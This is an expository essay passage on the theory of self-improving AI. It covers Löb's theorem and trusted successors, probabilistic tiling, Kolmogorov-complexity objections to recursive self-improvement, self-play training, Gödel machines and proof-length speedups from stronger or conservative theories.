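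### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) returns to the natural rule of accepting successors that are provably good, but changes the definition of "good". Originally, a program was good if every chain of accepted successors starting from it always took the chocolate. Under Payor's definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The definition refers to itself, but only inside the phrase "there is a proof that", so Gödel's method can construct it.

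Let P be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly if T proves that Y is good in Payor's sense. For P to be good, every successor it accepts must have a proof of goodness. P accepts only successors that have such a proof, so T can easily prove that P is good. P therefore accepts itself.

P can prove that each later successor will come with a proof, but not that any of these proofs is right. An outside observer who believes T is sound can follow the chain and conclude that every member takes the chocolate. Payor suggests, but has not proved, that the natural rule fails because one proof of fixed length has to establish that all future proofs are right, however long they are. The new definition requires only that a proof exist when each successor is created.

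P accepts everything that the natural rule accepts, and it also accepts a program that follows the natural rule. One reader worried that the self-referential definition might be constructed in several ways, and that programs using different versions would reject each other. The reader withdrew the objection because all the versions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

But P rejects a program that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists. To approve it, P would need a proof that whenever T proves such a proof exists, one does exist, and Löb's theorem rules this out. If T is Peano arithmetic, P also rejects a successor that looks for its proofs in set theory, because T cannot prove that whenever set theory proves something good, T does too. Like the step-counting rule, the idea only prevents a loss. Payor calls the result brittle and credits the idea to another forum user,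 Giles, who proposed it 13 years earlier.

### Two constructions from 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes two other ways around the obstacle. In *parametric polymorphism*, which Benja Fallenstein proposed, every generation uses the same theory, made by extending a theory such as Peano arithmetic with a symbol K for an unspecified whole number. The new axioms say that if K is greater than 0 and the extended theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with K − 1 in place of K.

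Suppose B acts only on a proof that its action is safe for the next K steps. A can then conclude that if K is greater than 0, the action is safe for K − 1 steps. A can approve B on these terms, B can approve a successor C on the same terms, and so on.

The theory is consistent. When K is 0, the new axioms hold automatically because they apply only when K is greater than 0, so everything the theory proves is true. This makes the new axioms true when K is 1, so everything the theory proves is true in that case too, and so on for every number. Reasoning from outside the theory, we can therefore make K as large as we like and conclude that the line acts safely for that many steps.

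An agent in the line of successors cannot reach this conclusion, because it can prove "if K is greater than 0, then my theory is consistent" but not that K is greater than 0. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory about an unspecified number. Still, parametric polymorphism makes the successor exactly as strong as its maker, so no strength is lost or gained.

The other construction is an *infinite descending sequence* of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, one for each generation. The axioms of each theory include Peano arithmetic and the principle that whatever the next theory proves is true. In this simple form the theories are inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index in a proof in U₀ gives a proof in U₁. U₀ can prove this, so it can prove that any arithmetical statement it proves is also a theorem of U₁ and therefore true. By Löb's theorem, U₀ then proves everything.

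The draft repairs this by making the trust conditional. In Uₙ, the axioms now state that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. For any particular n, Uₙ can prove by decoding n that it is not such a proof, so each agent trusts the next. The argument that made the theories inconsistent would need a proof that the condition holds for every n at once. Such a proof would establish that set theory is consistent, which these theories cannot prove.

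The line can then go on forever. By the reflection argument, each successor still proves less than its maker, but it never loses any of Peano arithmetic. The drawback is that U₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, and it concludes that the condition fails for some n. Every agent in the line therefore believes that set theory is inconsistent.

The theorem that lines of fully trusted successors must end covers only truthful agents, so it does not apply to this line, whose agents hold this false belief. Alexander's reply to infinite chains of theories is that they exist only for weaker languages, which is a separate reason why the ordinal argument survives. The construction only keeps the line from falling below a certain level, and it requires the agents to believe something false.

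Even when the logic works, a line of agents that trust one another may achieve nothing. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it can prove that its successor will press the button, it can leave the job to the successor, which can leave it to the next one, and so on forever.

### Acting on proofs without vouching for them

One can also accept Löb's theorem but deny that it creates an obstacle. When A finds a proof in T that an action is safe, it takes the action without first proving that T is sound. A could treat B's proofs in the same way, and if T is sound, neither agent's proofs will lead to an unsafe action. On this view, any definition of trust that prevents an agent from trusting itself must be a bad one.

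The argument works well while A is still running. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so B could search for proofs while A checked them and acted on them. This could save A a lot of time without requiring it to trust B. In a hand-over, however, A stops running and can't check B's proofs, so it has to decide in advance whether to let B act on them. If A acts only on proofs in T, it needs a proof in T that handing over to B is safe, which is the original problem.

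A's designers could give A a stronger theory, in which it can prove T sound, and restrict B to T. But B would then be weaker than A, and each later successor built this way would be weaker still. The designers could instead instruct A to hand over to any program that reasons in T and follows the same rules. This would prevent the loss if T is sound, but A would be relying on the designers' trust in T and would have verified only that B meets their description.

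### Tiling with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, and recent work on tiling has mostly moved toward probabilistic reasoning. In *seeking collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look much less suspicious. Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still studying tiling.

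Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent's policy assigns an action to every observation it might make. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix how the agent responds to certain other observations. The agents follow *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

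In one version of this decision theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. The tiling theorem for this version assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is another in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then behaves as if it had. The two policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This protects the agent's existing design, including any safeguards, but it also means that the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. A modification that freed 30 units of memory would add no value if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

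An agent that chooses its whole policy at once decides all its future actions in advance, which is unrealistic and does not fit the Vingean principle. Another version chooses each action separately, but Demski and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove that it tiles. They assume that each self-modification can change the response to only one observation, and that the agent knows how valuable its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

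*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) weakens this assumption. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best alternative. The paper also shows that the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds, given further conditions on how its choices affect one another or on how much it explores. A low average error is not very reassuring for a hand-over, because one bad decision may be permanent. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will always need some limits on self-modification, since an agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

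In a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, the agent thinks that any action might disrupt its own computation, whereas Demski had previously treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski calls this change an incremental improvement. In *Coherent care* (2026), Demski reports having many ideas for the next tiling theorem but difficulty settling on an achievable one.

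## Whether a program can write one that contains more than itself

The Löbian obstacle limits what a maker can prove about its successor. Some critics of self-improvement raise a separate objection, unrelated to proof or trust, that a program cannot write another that contains more information than it does. The objection starts from a theorem that is easy to derive.

### The bound

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since hardly any such list can be printed by a program much shorter than the list. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

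Suppose a program A runs without any input and prints a program B. We can turn the shortest program that prints A's code into one that prints B by adding instructions to run the code it prints. So K(B), the length of the shortest program that prints B, is at most K(A) + c, where c is the length of the added instructions and is the same for every A and B.

Adding more successors barely loosens this bound. To print the millionth successor, we only have to add an instruction to repeat the step a million times, and writing down that number takes about 20 bits.

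*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general bound. If a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) + c, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. Anything program A reads before writing program B, including a list of random numbers, can therefore add to B's complexity.

The bound applies only to singling out one particular text. A short program can print every possible text in order of length and will eventually print programs far more complex than itself, but it can't pick one of them out. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the universe in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. The laws of physics might fit into 500 bits, so a very short program could print the entire history of the universe. A program that printed only the Earth would have to be much longer, because it would also have to specify where the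 Earth is.

### The argument against self-improvement

Anton Troynikov, who posts on Twitter as atroyn, used this bound to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, quotes most of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the state of the world correctly from the available information.
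2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.
3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity.
4. Recursive self-improvement requires a program to write a more intelligent one, and therefore one with a higher complexity than its own.
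5. No program can do this.

Strictly, the bound allows an increase of up to c bits, but that would not sustain a long series of improvements. Troynikov defends the third premise by contradiction. If a less complex program could predict the world equally well, the original's complexity would not have been the minimum for that level of intelligence.

An earlier LessWrong post starts from the desired successor instead. Suppose S is the code of an intelligence strictly better than any program with complexity below K(S). A program much simpler than S can't reach S by rewriting itself, however many times it does so, unless it prints all possible texts, including S. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a much better successor has to be that complex. One commenter pointed out that the complexity available to a real AI includes everything it can read, which may be most of what humanity knows.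 The size of the hardware hardly affects complexity, because doubling the memory in a design may change only one number.

### Why complexity is not ability

The third premise is the weak one, because mistakes add complexity too. The LessWrong reply compares an ideal reasoner, which a short program can specify, with a flawed one that makes a different mistake in each situation. Describing all those mistakes may take a very long program.

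A commenter there gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. If each point is two 32-bit numbers, the hundred points take 6,400 bits. The parabola needs five numbers, or 160 bits, and is more accurate between the points. The program with the hundred points could fit a parabola to them and write the better program itself. Its successor would be simpler and more intelligent by Troynikov's own definition.

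Troynikov's defence of the premise works only if the original program is already the simplest one at its level. K(A) is the length of the shortest program that makes exactly A's predictions, including A's mistakes, and a much shorter program might make different predictions that are just as good overall. Another commenter grants that Troynikov may have meant to start with the simplest program at its level, but doubts that the first AI that people write would be close to that simple. If it were, the argument would be sound, apart from the constant c. Even then, the program might reach its predictions by writing and running better and better predictors, which most people would call self-improvement.

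Yudkowsky's essay also addresses a more mathematical version of the argument. No program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. A program may be able to decide this for all programs up to a certain size, but that size cannot exceed its own complexity by more than a constant. The argument concludes that an agent needs more complexity to solve more problems. Yudkowsky replies that this is only an upper limit, and that most programs fall far short of it. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. Adding random bits to an agent raises the limit by making the agent more complex, but doesn't help it solve anything.

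An agent that wanted a more complex successor would also have trouble checking that it had one. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal theory has a limit L, and the theory cannot prove that any particular text has complexity greater than L. They put L at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, while the largest AI models contain terabytes of information. So if A reasons only by proof, it could never establish that B's complexity was even a million bits.

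Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong reply, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Only the version that has played 10²⁰ games can already play well, but it has almost the same complexity as the version that has played one game, because the code that produces them differs only in the few characters that give the number of games.

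Finzi and colleagues try to measure what the extra games add. Their *epiplexity* is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can find in some data. To calculate it, they consider programs that run within a time limit and look for the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with its help. The epiplexity is the length of that program.

In one experiment, language models were trained to predict what happens to a row of 64 black or white cells when a simple rule is applied 48 times. With one rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, and there was little to learn. With another, they made no progress, because the result looked like random noise to them. With a third, their predictions kept improving as they trained, and the epiplexity was high. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. Computation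 can therefore produce a lot of structure for a limited observer to learn while adding hardly anything to Kolmogorov complexity.

### What a maker cannot deduce

Byrnes thinks Troynikov's argument contains one important truth, that an agent has to observe some things because it cannot deduce them. If somebody flips a coin a hundred times in a locked room, A has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of guessing all the results, and so does any successor A writes without seeing them. Byrnes adds that people who expect recursive self-improvement do not deny this. They expect the gains to come from conclusions an AI has not yet drawn, data it has not examined and plans it has not carried out.

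The *data-processing inequality* is the general version of this point in information theory. If everything A knows about the coin flips comes from certain data, nothing A computes from that data can contain more information about the flips than the data does. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the inequality but argue that it is little help in deciding which learning method is best, because all methods obey it.

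One example is a list in which exactly one entry is marked. If the list has 1,024 entries, finding the mark provides 10 bits of information. An agent with time to read half of the list gains 5.5 bits on average, and one with time to read all of it gains 10. A faster successor can therefore learn more from a list that its maker already had. If neither agent has the list, speed makes no difference.

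### Observation after the hand-over

The bound on B's complexity applies when A writes B, but B can take in new data afterward. A camera that sends a million bits per second delivers over 86 billion bits in a day. Although most of them may be predictable or useless, B can soon contain far more information than A ever did.

Alexander anticipates this objection to the theorem that a maker, A, outranks any successor, B, that it fully trusts. At any moment, B has made only finitely many observations. We could tell A what they were and then ask both agents to list what they know. A would still outrank B.

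This reply compares B with a version of A that has the same data, so B can still know more than A knew at the hand-over, for example if B has since read a thermometer that A never saw. In effect, Alexander credits the gain to the data rather than to the hand-over. That is fair if A could have read the thermometer itself, because the net capability gain compares B with what A could have done by carrying on.

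It is not fair if A could never have used the data. In the example of the machine with 100 units of memory, A had 40 units of working space and B had 70. If analysing a video takes 50 units, B can do it and A can't. If B then told A what it learned, A would gain something it could not have obtained with its own resources, and that gain would be due to the hand-over.

There is an even stronger reply for ordinals. Suppose A knows that B will be truthful whatever it observes. A can write a program that prints every notation B would list after any possible finite record of observations. A knows that this program is a notation, and its ordinal is at least as high as any score B could reach. A therefore outscores B without having to know what B observed.

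Yudkowsky similarly reasons that a closed system with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have and its reaction to each. An agent that looks at the stars learns where it is in the universe, but probably learns no mathematics that it could not have learned with its eyes closed.

Testimony is an exception. Alexander describes an agent that accepts ε₀ as an ordinal because a mathematics professor said so. If B believes whatever the professor says, B will be truthful only if the professor is right, so A cannot know that B will be truthful no matter what B hears. After a lecture, B may know larger ordinals than A. If A trusts the professor, it can overtake B again by hearing the same lecture. Otherwise, B may stay ahead, but A no longer knows that B is truthful.

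Yudkowsky's extreme case is a light in the sky that flashes correct answers to the halting problem. An agent that happened to trust the light would gain abilities that no closed system could have, but neither the agent nor its maker would have a good reason to trust the light.

### Two makers

Information can also come from another agent. Alexander's theorem applies only if the maker knows its successor's code. Alexander points out that two agents could each write part of a successor and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the successor. But neither knows all of its code, so the theorem does not rule out that it outscores both of them.

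For a successor to outscore both its makers, A and A′, the parts they contribute have to interact. Merging two lists of notations would not be enough. If A knows the code of its own part and knows that everything this part lists is a notation, then by the theorem that part scores lower than A. The same goes for A′, so the merged list scores lower than the better of the two makers. Suppose instead that A has a powerful method for turning any notation into one for a much larger ordinal but knows only small ordinals to start from, and that A′ recognises one enormous ordinal but has only weak methods for going beyond it. A successor that applies A's method to the enormous ordinal could outscore them both.

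Secrecy only prevents the makers from catching up with the successor. If A′ showed A its part of the code, the successor would be exactly the same, but A would then know the enormous ordinal and could outscore the successor. As with observation, the gain comes from information that each maker lacked. The successor's complexity can be as high as K(A) + K(A′) + c bits, which may be nearly twice that of either maker.

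The possibility of a second maker completes Alexander's comparison with the Knight-Darwin Law. Darwin and other naturalists noticed that even self-fertilising plants occasionally cross with others, for instance when a storm damages the part that keeps the pollen in. An occasional second maker might likewise keep a line of trusted successors going.

But creating a successor jointly may not help if the two parents are closely related. Suppose a single agent, A₀, created both A and A′ without help. If A₀ can work out the code and truthfulness of their joint successor from what it knows about A and A′, then the successor scores lower than A₀, even if A and A′ keep secrets from each other. The complexity bound gives a similar result. If A and A′ have received no outside information, A₀'s code determines everything they do, so their successor's complexity is at most K(A₀) plus a constant. Alexander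 suggests that the law might therefore extend to grandparents, so that no line of agents could continue forever if each were the only grandparent of a later one.

Alexander draws tentative lessons for AI policy. People who want robust AI systems might create many different kinds that can collaborate on successors, while people who worry about losing control might allow only one system or keep systems isolated from each other. Isolation would be a weak safeguard if it relied on this theorem alone, because a line of systems with one maker each can still be extremely long.

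### Training without outside data

AI developers have begun training language models on material the models generate, to test how far a system can improve without outside information. In the simplest version, a model produces text and its successor learns to imitate it. Zenil and colleagues show that the best successor under this objective is an exact copy. The successor's expected error is the unpredictability of the original model's text plus a penalty for any difference between the two models, and the penalty is zero only if they are identical.

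In practice, the successor learns from a limited sample, which makes things worse. Suppose a model chooses among several possible outputs, and each successor copies the frequencies in a sample of N of its predecessor's outputs. If we measure diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ, each round removes, on average, a fraction 1/N of it. With samples of 100, half the diversity is gone after about 69 rounds. Eventually only one output remains, and which one depends on chance.

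Outside data can prevent this drift even if its share of each round's material falls towards zero, provided that the share does not fall too fast. Zenil and colleagues consider a model in which each round mixes in some material from a fixed outside source, and they calculate how much of the original mismatch with that source remains. Ignoring sampling error, if the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the mismatch after 99 rounds is 1/100 of the original, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the mismatch never falls below half of the original.

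Outside information can come from sources other than data written by people. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who wins, and a program that writes proofs can learn from a proof checker. Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement needs some test whose result does not depend on the model's current beliefs. The title of their paper suggests that only "symbolic model synthesis" can meet this need, but their definition of the term includes any neural network that builds explicit models and tests them, so their argument is against closed loops of imitation rather than neural networks themselves.

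The risks are greater when a model also judges its own work. In R-Zero, one copy of a language model writes mathematics problems and another solves them, and the most common answer counts as correct. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran this system for 15 rounds with a small model. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

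To detect the problem early, they trained another small model on each round's material and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's material. The difference fell to zero in round 3, which suggests the system had already stopped producing anything new. They propose stopping once the difference stays below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. This avoids the decline but does not supply the missing information.

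*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a model had to infer its own criteria for judging conversations. Its judgments got worse over successive rounds, even though the conversations stayed the same, because its criteria drifted. Each round's criticism looked reasonable by itself. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that self-play normally collapses when nothing controls which data enter the training set or nothing ties the reward to reality.

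Self-play can still teach a model a good deal. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started with two small neural networks with random settings. One writes short programs, an interpreter runs them, and the other learns to predict their output. The program writer earns a reward when the output would push the learner further along the path on which it has been improving. Although neither network trains on natural data, the learner's predictions of real text, images, music and speech improve steadily as the researchers spend more computing power. (They did use the learner's results on real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, so a little outside information got in.)

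The choice of programs matters. The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers drew programs at random. The program writer had discovered the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs did not contain them. The interpreter probably helps too, because it always runs the programs correctly, whereas R-Zero's most common answer may be wrong.

These results are compatible with the data-processing inequality. During a test, the learner sees the beginning of a text or melody and predicts what comes next. Self-play has made it better at finding patterns in what it sees, but the information about that particular sequence comes from the sequence itself. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns from facts about a particular world, which a model can learn only through contact with that world. With enough computing power, the learner might become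 very good at predicting unfamiliar sequences, but it would still have to read that Paris is the capital of France.

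## Gains in speed and memory

A successor that cannot reach any new conclusions may still reach its conclusions faster or using less memory. Whether this makes the hand-over worthwhile depends largely on how much time the successor has left to work.

### The break-even horizon

In the earlier example of a machine with 100 units of memory, A can run four 10-unit calculations at a time and B can run seven. Suppose A spends 30 hours writing B, 65 hours proving that B gives the same answers and 5 hours copying its knowledge across, and does no other work during those 100 hours. If H hours remain when A starts, A would complete 4H calculation-hours by carrying on, while B would complete 7(H − 100) after the hand-over. The hand-over is therefore a gain only if H is more than about 233. With a deadline in 200 hours, A would complete 800 calculation-hours and B only 700, so A should carry on.

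If the hand-over takes C hours and B works s times as fast as A, the break-even horizon is sC/(s − 1). For a hand-over that takes 100 hours, the horizon is 10,100 hours if B is 1% faster than A, 200 hours if B is twice as fast, and slightly over 100 hours if B is a thousand times as fast. Once B is twice as fast as A, halving the hand-over time shortens the horizon as much as any further increase in speed could.

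The gain from freed memory also shrinks when successors repeat the step. B's program fills only 30 units, so even a successor that took up no space could run only ten calculations at a time instead of seven. If it took the same resources, that hand-over would need 333 hours to break even. Speed has no such obvious limit. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. But Blum constructed these problems for his proof, and most practical jobs probably require some minimum amount of work from any successor.

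### Speed and range

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, distinguishes a system's speed from what it could ever learn. Hall imagines the same software running a thousand times as fast, on hardware of the same price, ten years after the first human-level AI. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to call such a system more powerful than a person. Yet it could learn only what the slower version would eventually have learned. A chimpanzee will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long it works, and presumably a much faster chimpanzee wouldn't either.

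Hall asks whether there is some level of learning ability, which he calls *universality*, at which a system can improve itself without limit. The ability to create an equal is not enough, because people might build an AI exactly as capable as themselves, and that AI might build another, without any of the AIs becoming more capable than people.

The evidence against universality includes decades of learning programs that stalled, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. A more general argument is that a system learns quickly only if it starts with strong assumptions, which restrict what it can learn. Hall finds a comparison with science more convincing. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but science as a whole shows no sign of an upper limit. If we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them. Hall concludes that universality is possible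 and that machines may eventually be faster and have more capacity than people, but will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

This argument is suggestive at best, since science may have a limit it has not yet approached. Scientists also make new observations and adopt unproved assumptions, so their progress does not contradict Alexander's theorem about fully trusted successors. Hall worries that a single mind, however fast, might become too set in its ways to find the right idea, whereas a community can try many different assumptions. B might therefore gain more from its freed memory by running a second program that searches differently than by giving all 30 units to its usual method.

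### The Gödel machine

The break-even calculation assumed that A knew how fast B would be and how long the checking would take. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that must prove that a change is worth the resources it uses before making it. A *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the computer's time. It also has a formal theory whose axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

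1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. They can add only axioms and valid deductions to a proof, so they cannot write an incorrect one. They can also delete theorems they no longer need, which frees memory.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate replacement for some or all of the machine's code, possibly including the searcher.
3. The machine checks whether the last theorem in the proof has the form "switching to this replacement at time t gives higher utility than continuing with the present program".
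4. If it does, and t has not yet passed, the machine commits to the switch, waits until t has passed and runs the replacement. Otherwise the search goes on.

The condition in step 3 requires more than an improvement on the present problem solver, because the present program would continue to search. Suppose a replacement is worth 70, but the machine would otherwise find one worth 90 an hour later, less 5 for the extra search. Continuing is then worth 85, so the machine should not switch, even if its present problem solver is worth only 40. This is the net capability gain measured in utility, but with a baseline that also includes any better successors the maker would have found by continuing.

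Under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal" if the theory is consistent. This means only that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find. The proof is short because the theorem in step 3 already makes this comparison. The optimality theorem does not cover programs the searcher would never find, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever switch.

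Consistency is also too weak an assumption for the theorem in general, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. It is enough if a finite calculation can settle the comparison in step 3, since that calculation, formalized in the theory, would refute a false claim. Otherwise the theory has to be sound. In both cases, the axioms about the hardware and the environment have to be true.

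Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, while the axioms state that pressing a lever earns a reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever. In another, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should leave at once and plan the details of its route later.

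These proofs are short because the axioms contain nearly everything that matters to the outcome. For most useful rewrites, the axioms leave out more. A new learning method may work well because of some pattern in the environment, and if the axioms do not imply that the pattern exists, the machine cannot prove that the method will help. Even if a proof exists, the machine may not have the time or memory to find it. Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, any nontrivial question about what it computes. He reasonably replies that the theorem concerns infinitely many cases, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime.

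The Löbian obstacle rules out other rewrites as well. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher finds replacements sooner, which helps only if the replacements are good. The machine will judge them by its own theorems, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove in general that those theorems are true. The machine may avoid this problem with a more modest rewrite that keeps the searcher on its old timetable and gives the saved time to the problem solver. The searcher would then find the same replacements at the same times as before, so the machine would have to prove only that the extra time helped the problem solver.

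People often adopt a method because it worked when they tried it, and some of Schmidhuber's earlier programs kept or undid changes according to the rewards that followed. So Schmidhuber seems wrong that humans, like the Gödel machine, could not do much about improvements that have no proof, which is his reason for not worrying about them. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and later systems inspired by it replace the proof with tests.

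### Shorter proofs

If a program looks for proofs by trying every possible text in order of length, extra speed does not help much. If each additional symbol multiplies the number of texts by ten, a program that runs a thousand times as fast can reach proofs only three symbols longer in the same time. Cutting the proof from 60 symbols to 30 would reduce the number of texts from about 10⁶⁰ to 10³⁰. So B may gain far more from axioms that allow shorter proofs than from faster code.

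Even two theories with the same theorems can have proofs of very different lengths. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, compare two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. One set includes induction. The other has a separate axiom for each prime number p, which lists the p possible remainders when a number is divided by p. For each n, both sets prove that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by each number up to 2^(2^n). With induction, the length of the proof grows only as a power of n. Without it, any proof has to use an axiom of more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols. For n = 5, that axiom is over two billion symbols long.

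A stronger theory can shorten proofs even more. Consider the claim that no proof in Peano arithmetic with at most N symbols ends in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove this by checking every proof up to that length. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) shows that the length of even the shortest proof in Peano arithmetic grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. But if we add the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, the claim follows immediately, and the proof is not much longer than N written in digits.

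Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a more general result in 1971. Let T be Peano arithmetic and let α be any sentence that T does not prove. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of some length n when α is an axiom, but no proof in T of length f(n) or less. Pudlak gives their argument:

1. Suppose that some f were an exception, so that T always had a proof of length at most f(n).
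2. For any sentence φ, the statement "α or φ" has a short proof from α, and we can calculate its length.
3. If T proves "α or φ" at all, it therefore does so within a length that we can also calculate. A program could find out by checking every proof up to that length.
4. But T proves "α or φ" exactly if φ follows from T together with the negation of α. The program could therefore decide what follows from that theory, and no program can do this for a consistent theory with so much arithmetic.

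The argument does not depend on α being true. Adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is *in*consistent would shorten some proofs just as much, so finding short proofs is no evidence that B's axioms are true. If A reasons in Peano arithmetic and B adds the true axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, B may prove some of A's theorems far sooner than A could, but A cannot prove that B's axioms are even consistent. A could ask B to rewrite each proof in Peano arithmetic, but that would bring back the enormous proofs that B was supposed to avoid.

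### Conservative successors

A *conservative extension* of a theory adds vocabulary and axioms but proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. The theory ACA₀ extends Peano arithmetic in this way by adding sets of whole numbers. Its axioms state that every property we can define in arithmetic has a corresponding set, and that induction holds for sets. As *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) explains, we can turn any ACA₀ proof of a statement about numbers alone into a proof in Peano arithmetic, though the new proof may be far longer.

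For example, let Cₙ be the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent if we restrict induction to formulas with at most n alternations between "for every" and "there is". Peano arithmetic proves each Cₙ, but Friedman (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, notes that the proof takes at least n bits. Let n be a tower of k twos, which is 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 for the first four values of k. Solovay (2002), in a reply with the same title, states that ACA₀ has a proof of Cₙ of at most Ck² bits, where C is a constant that is not especially large. For k = 5, the ACA₀ proof takes at most 25C bits, while the proof in Peano arithmetic takes at least 2^65,536 bits, a number with 19,729 digits.

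Some conservative extensions shorten proofs much less. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) mentions two weaker theories, WKL₀ and RCA₀, where proofs in RCA₀ are at most polynomially longer than proofs in WKL₀.

If A reasons in Peano arithmetic, it can prove that ACA₀ is conservative over it. *Finitist proofs of conservation* (Friedman, 1999) shows that a small part of Peano arithmetic is enough for the proof. So if B reasons in ACA₀, A can prove quite a lot about B, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

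| Claim about B | Can A prove it? |
|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic proves everything that B concludes about numbers | Yes |
| If A's theory is consistent, so is B's | Yes |
| B's theory is consistent | No |
| If B concludes φ, then φ is true (for a given φ about numbers) | Only if A can already prove φ |

The last row again follows from Löb's theorem. A can prove that B is as reliable about numbers as A is, but cannot prove that either of them is reliable.

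Under Wei Dai's rule for the chocolate game, a program accepts any successor that provably takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that its maker would accept. Suppose the maker looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the successor applies the same test but looks for proofs in ACA₀. The successor passes because the test concerns only programs, which numbers can encode, and Peano arithmetic can prove that ACA₀ is conservative over it, meaning that ACA₀ proves no new statements about numbers. In the game an oracle finds the proofs, but a real successor might find them much sooner than its maker. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) explains that finitists, who accept only reasoning about finite objects, can similarly use certain theories about infinite sets to prove simple claims about numbers. They don't need to check each proof, because they can prove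 by finitist means that these theories are conservative.

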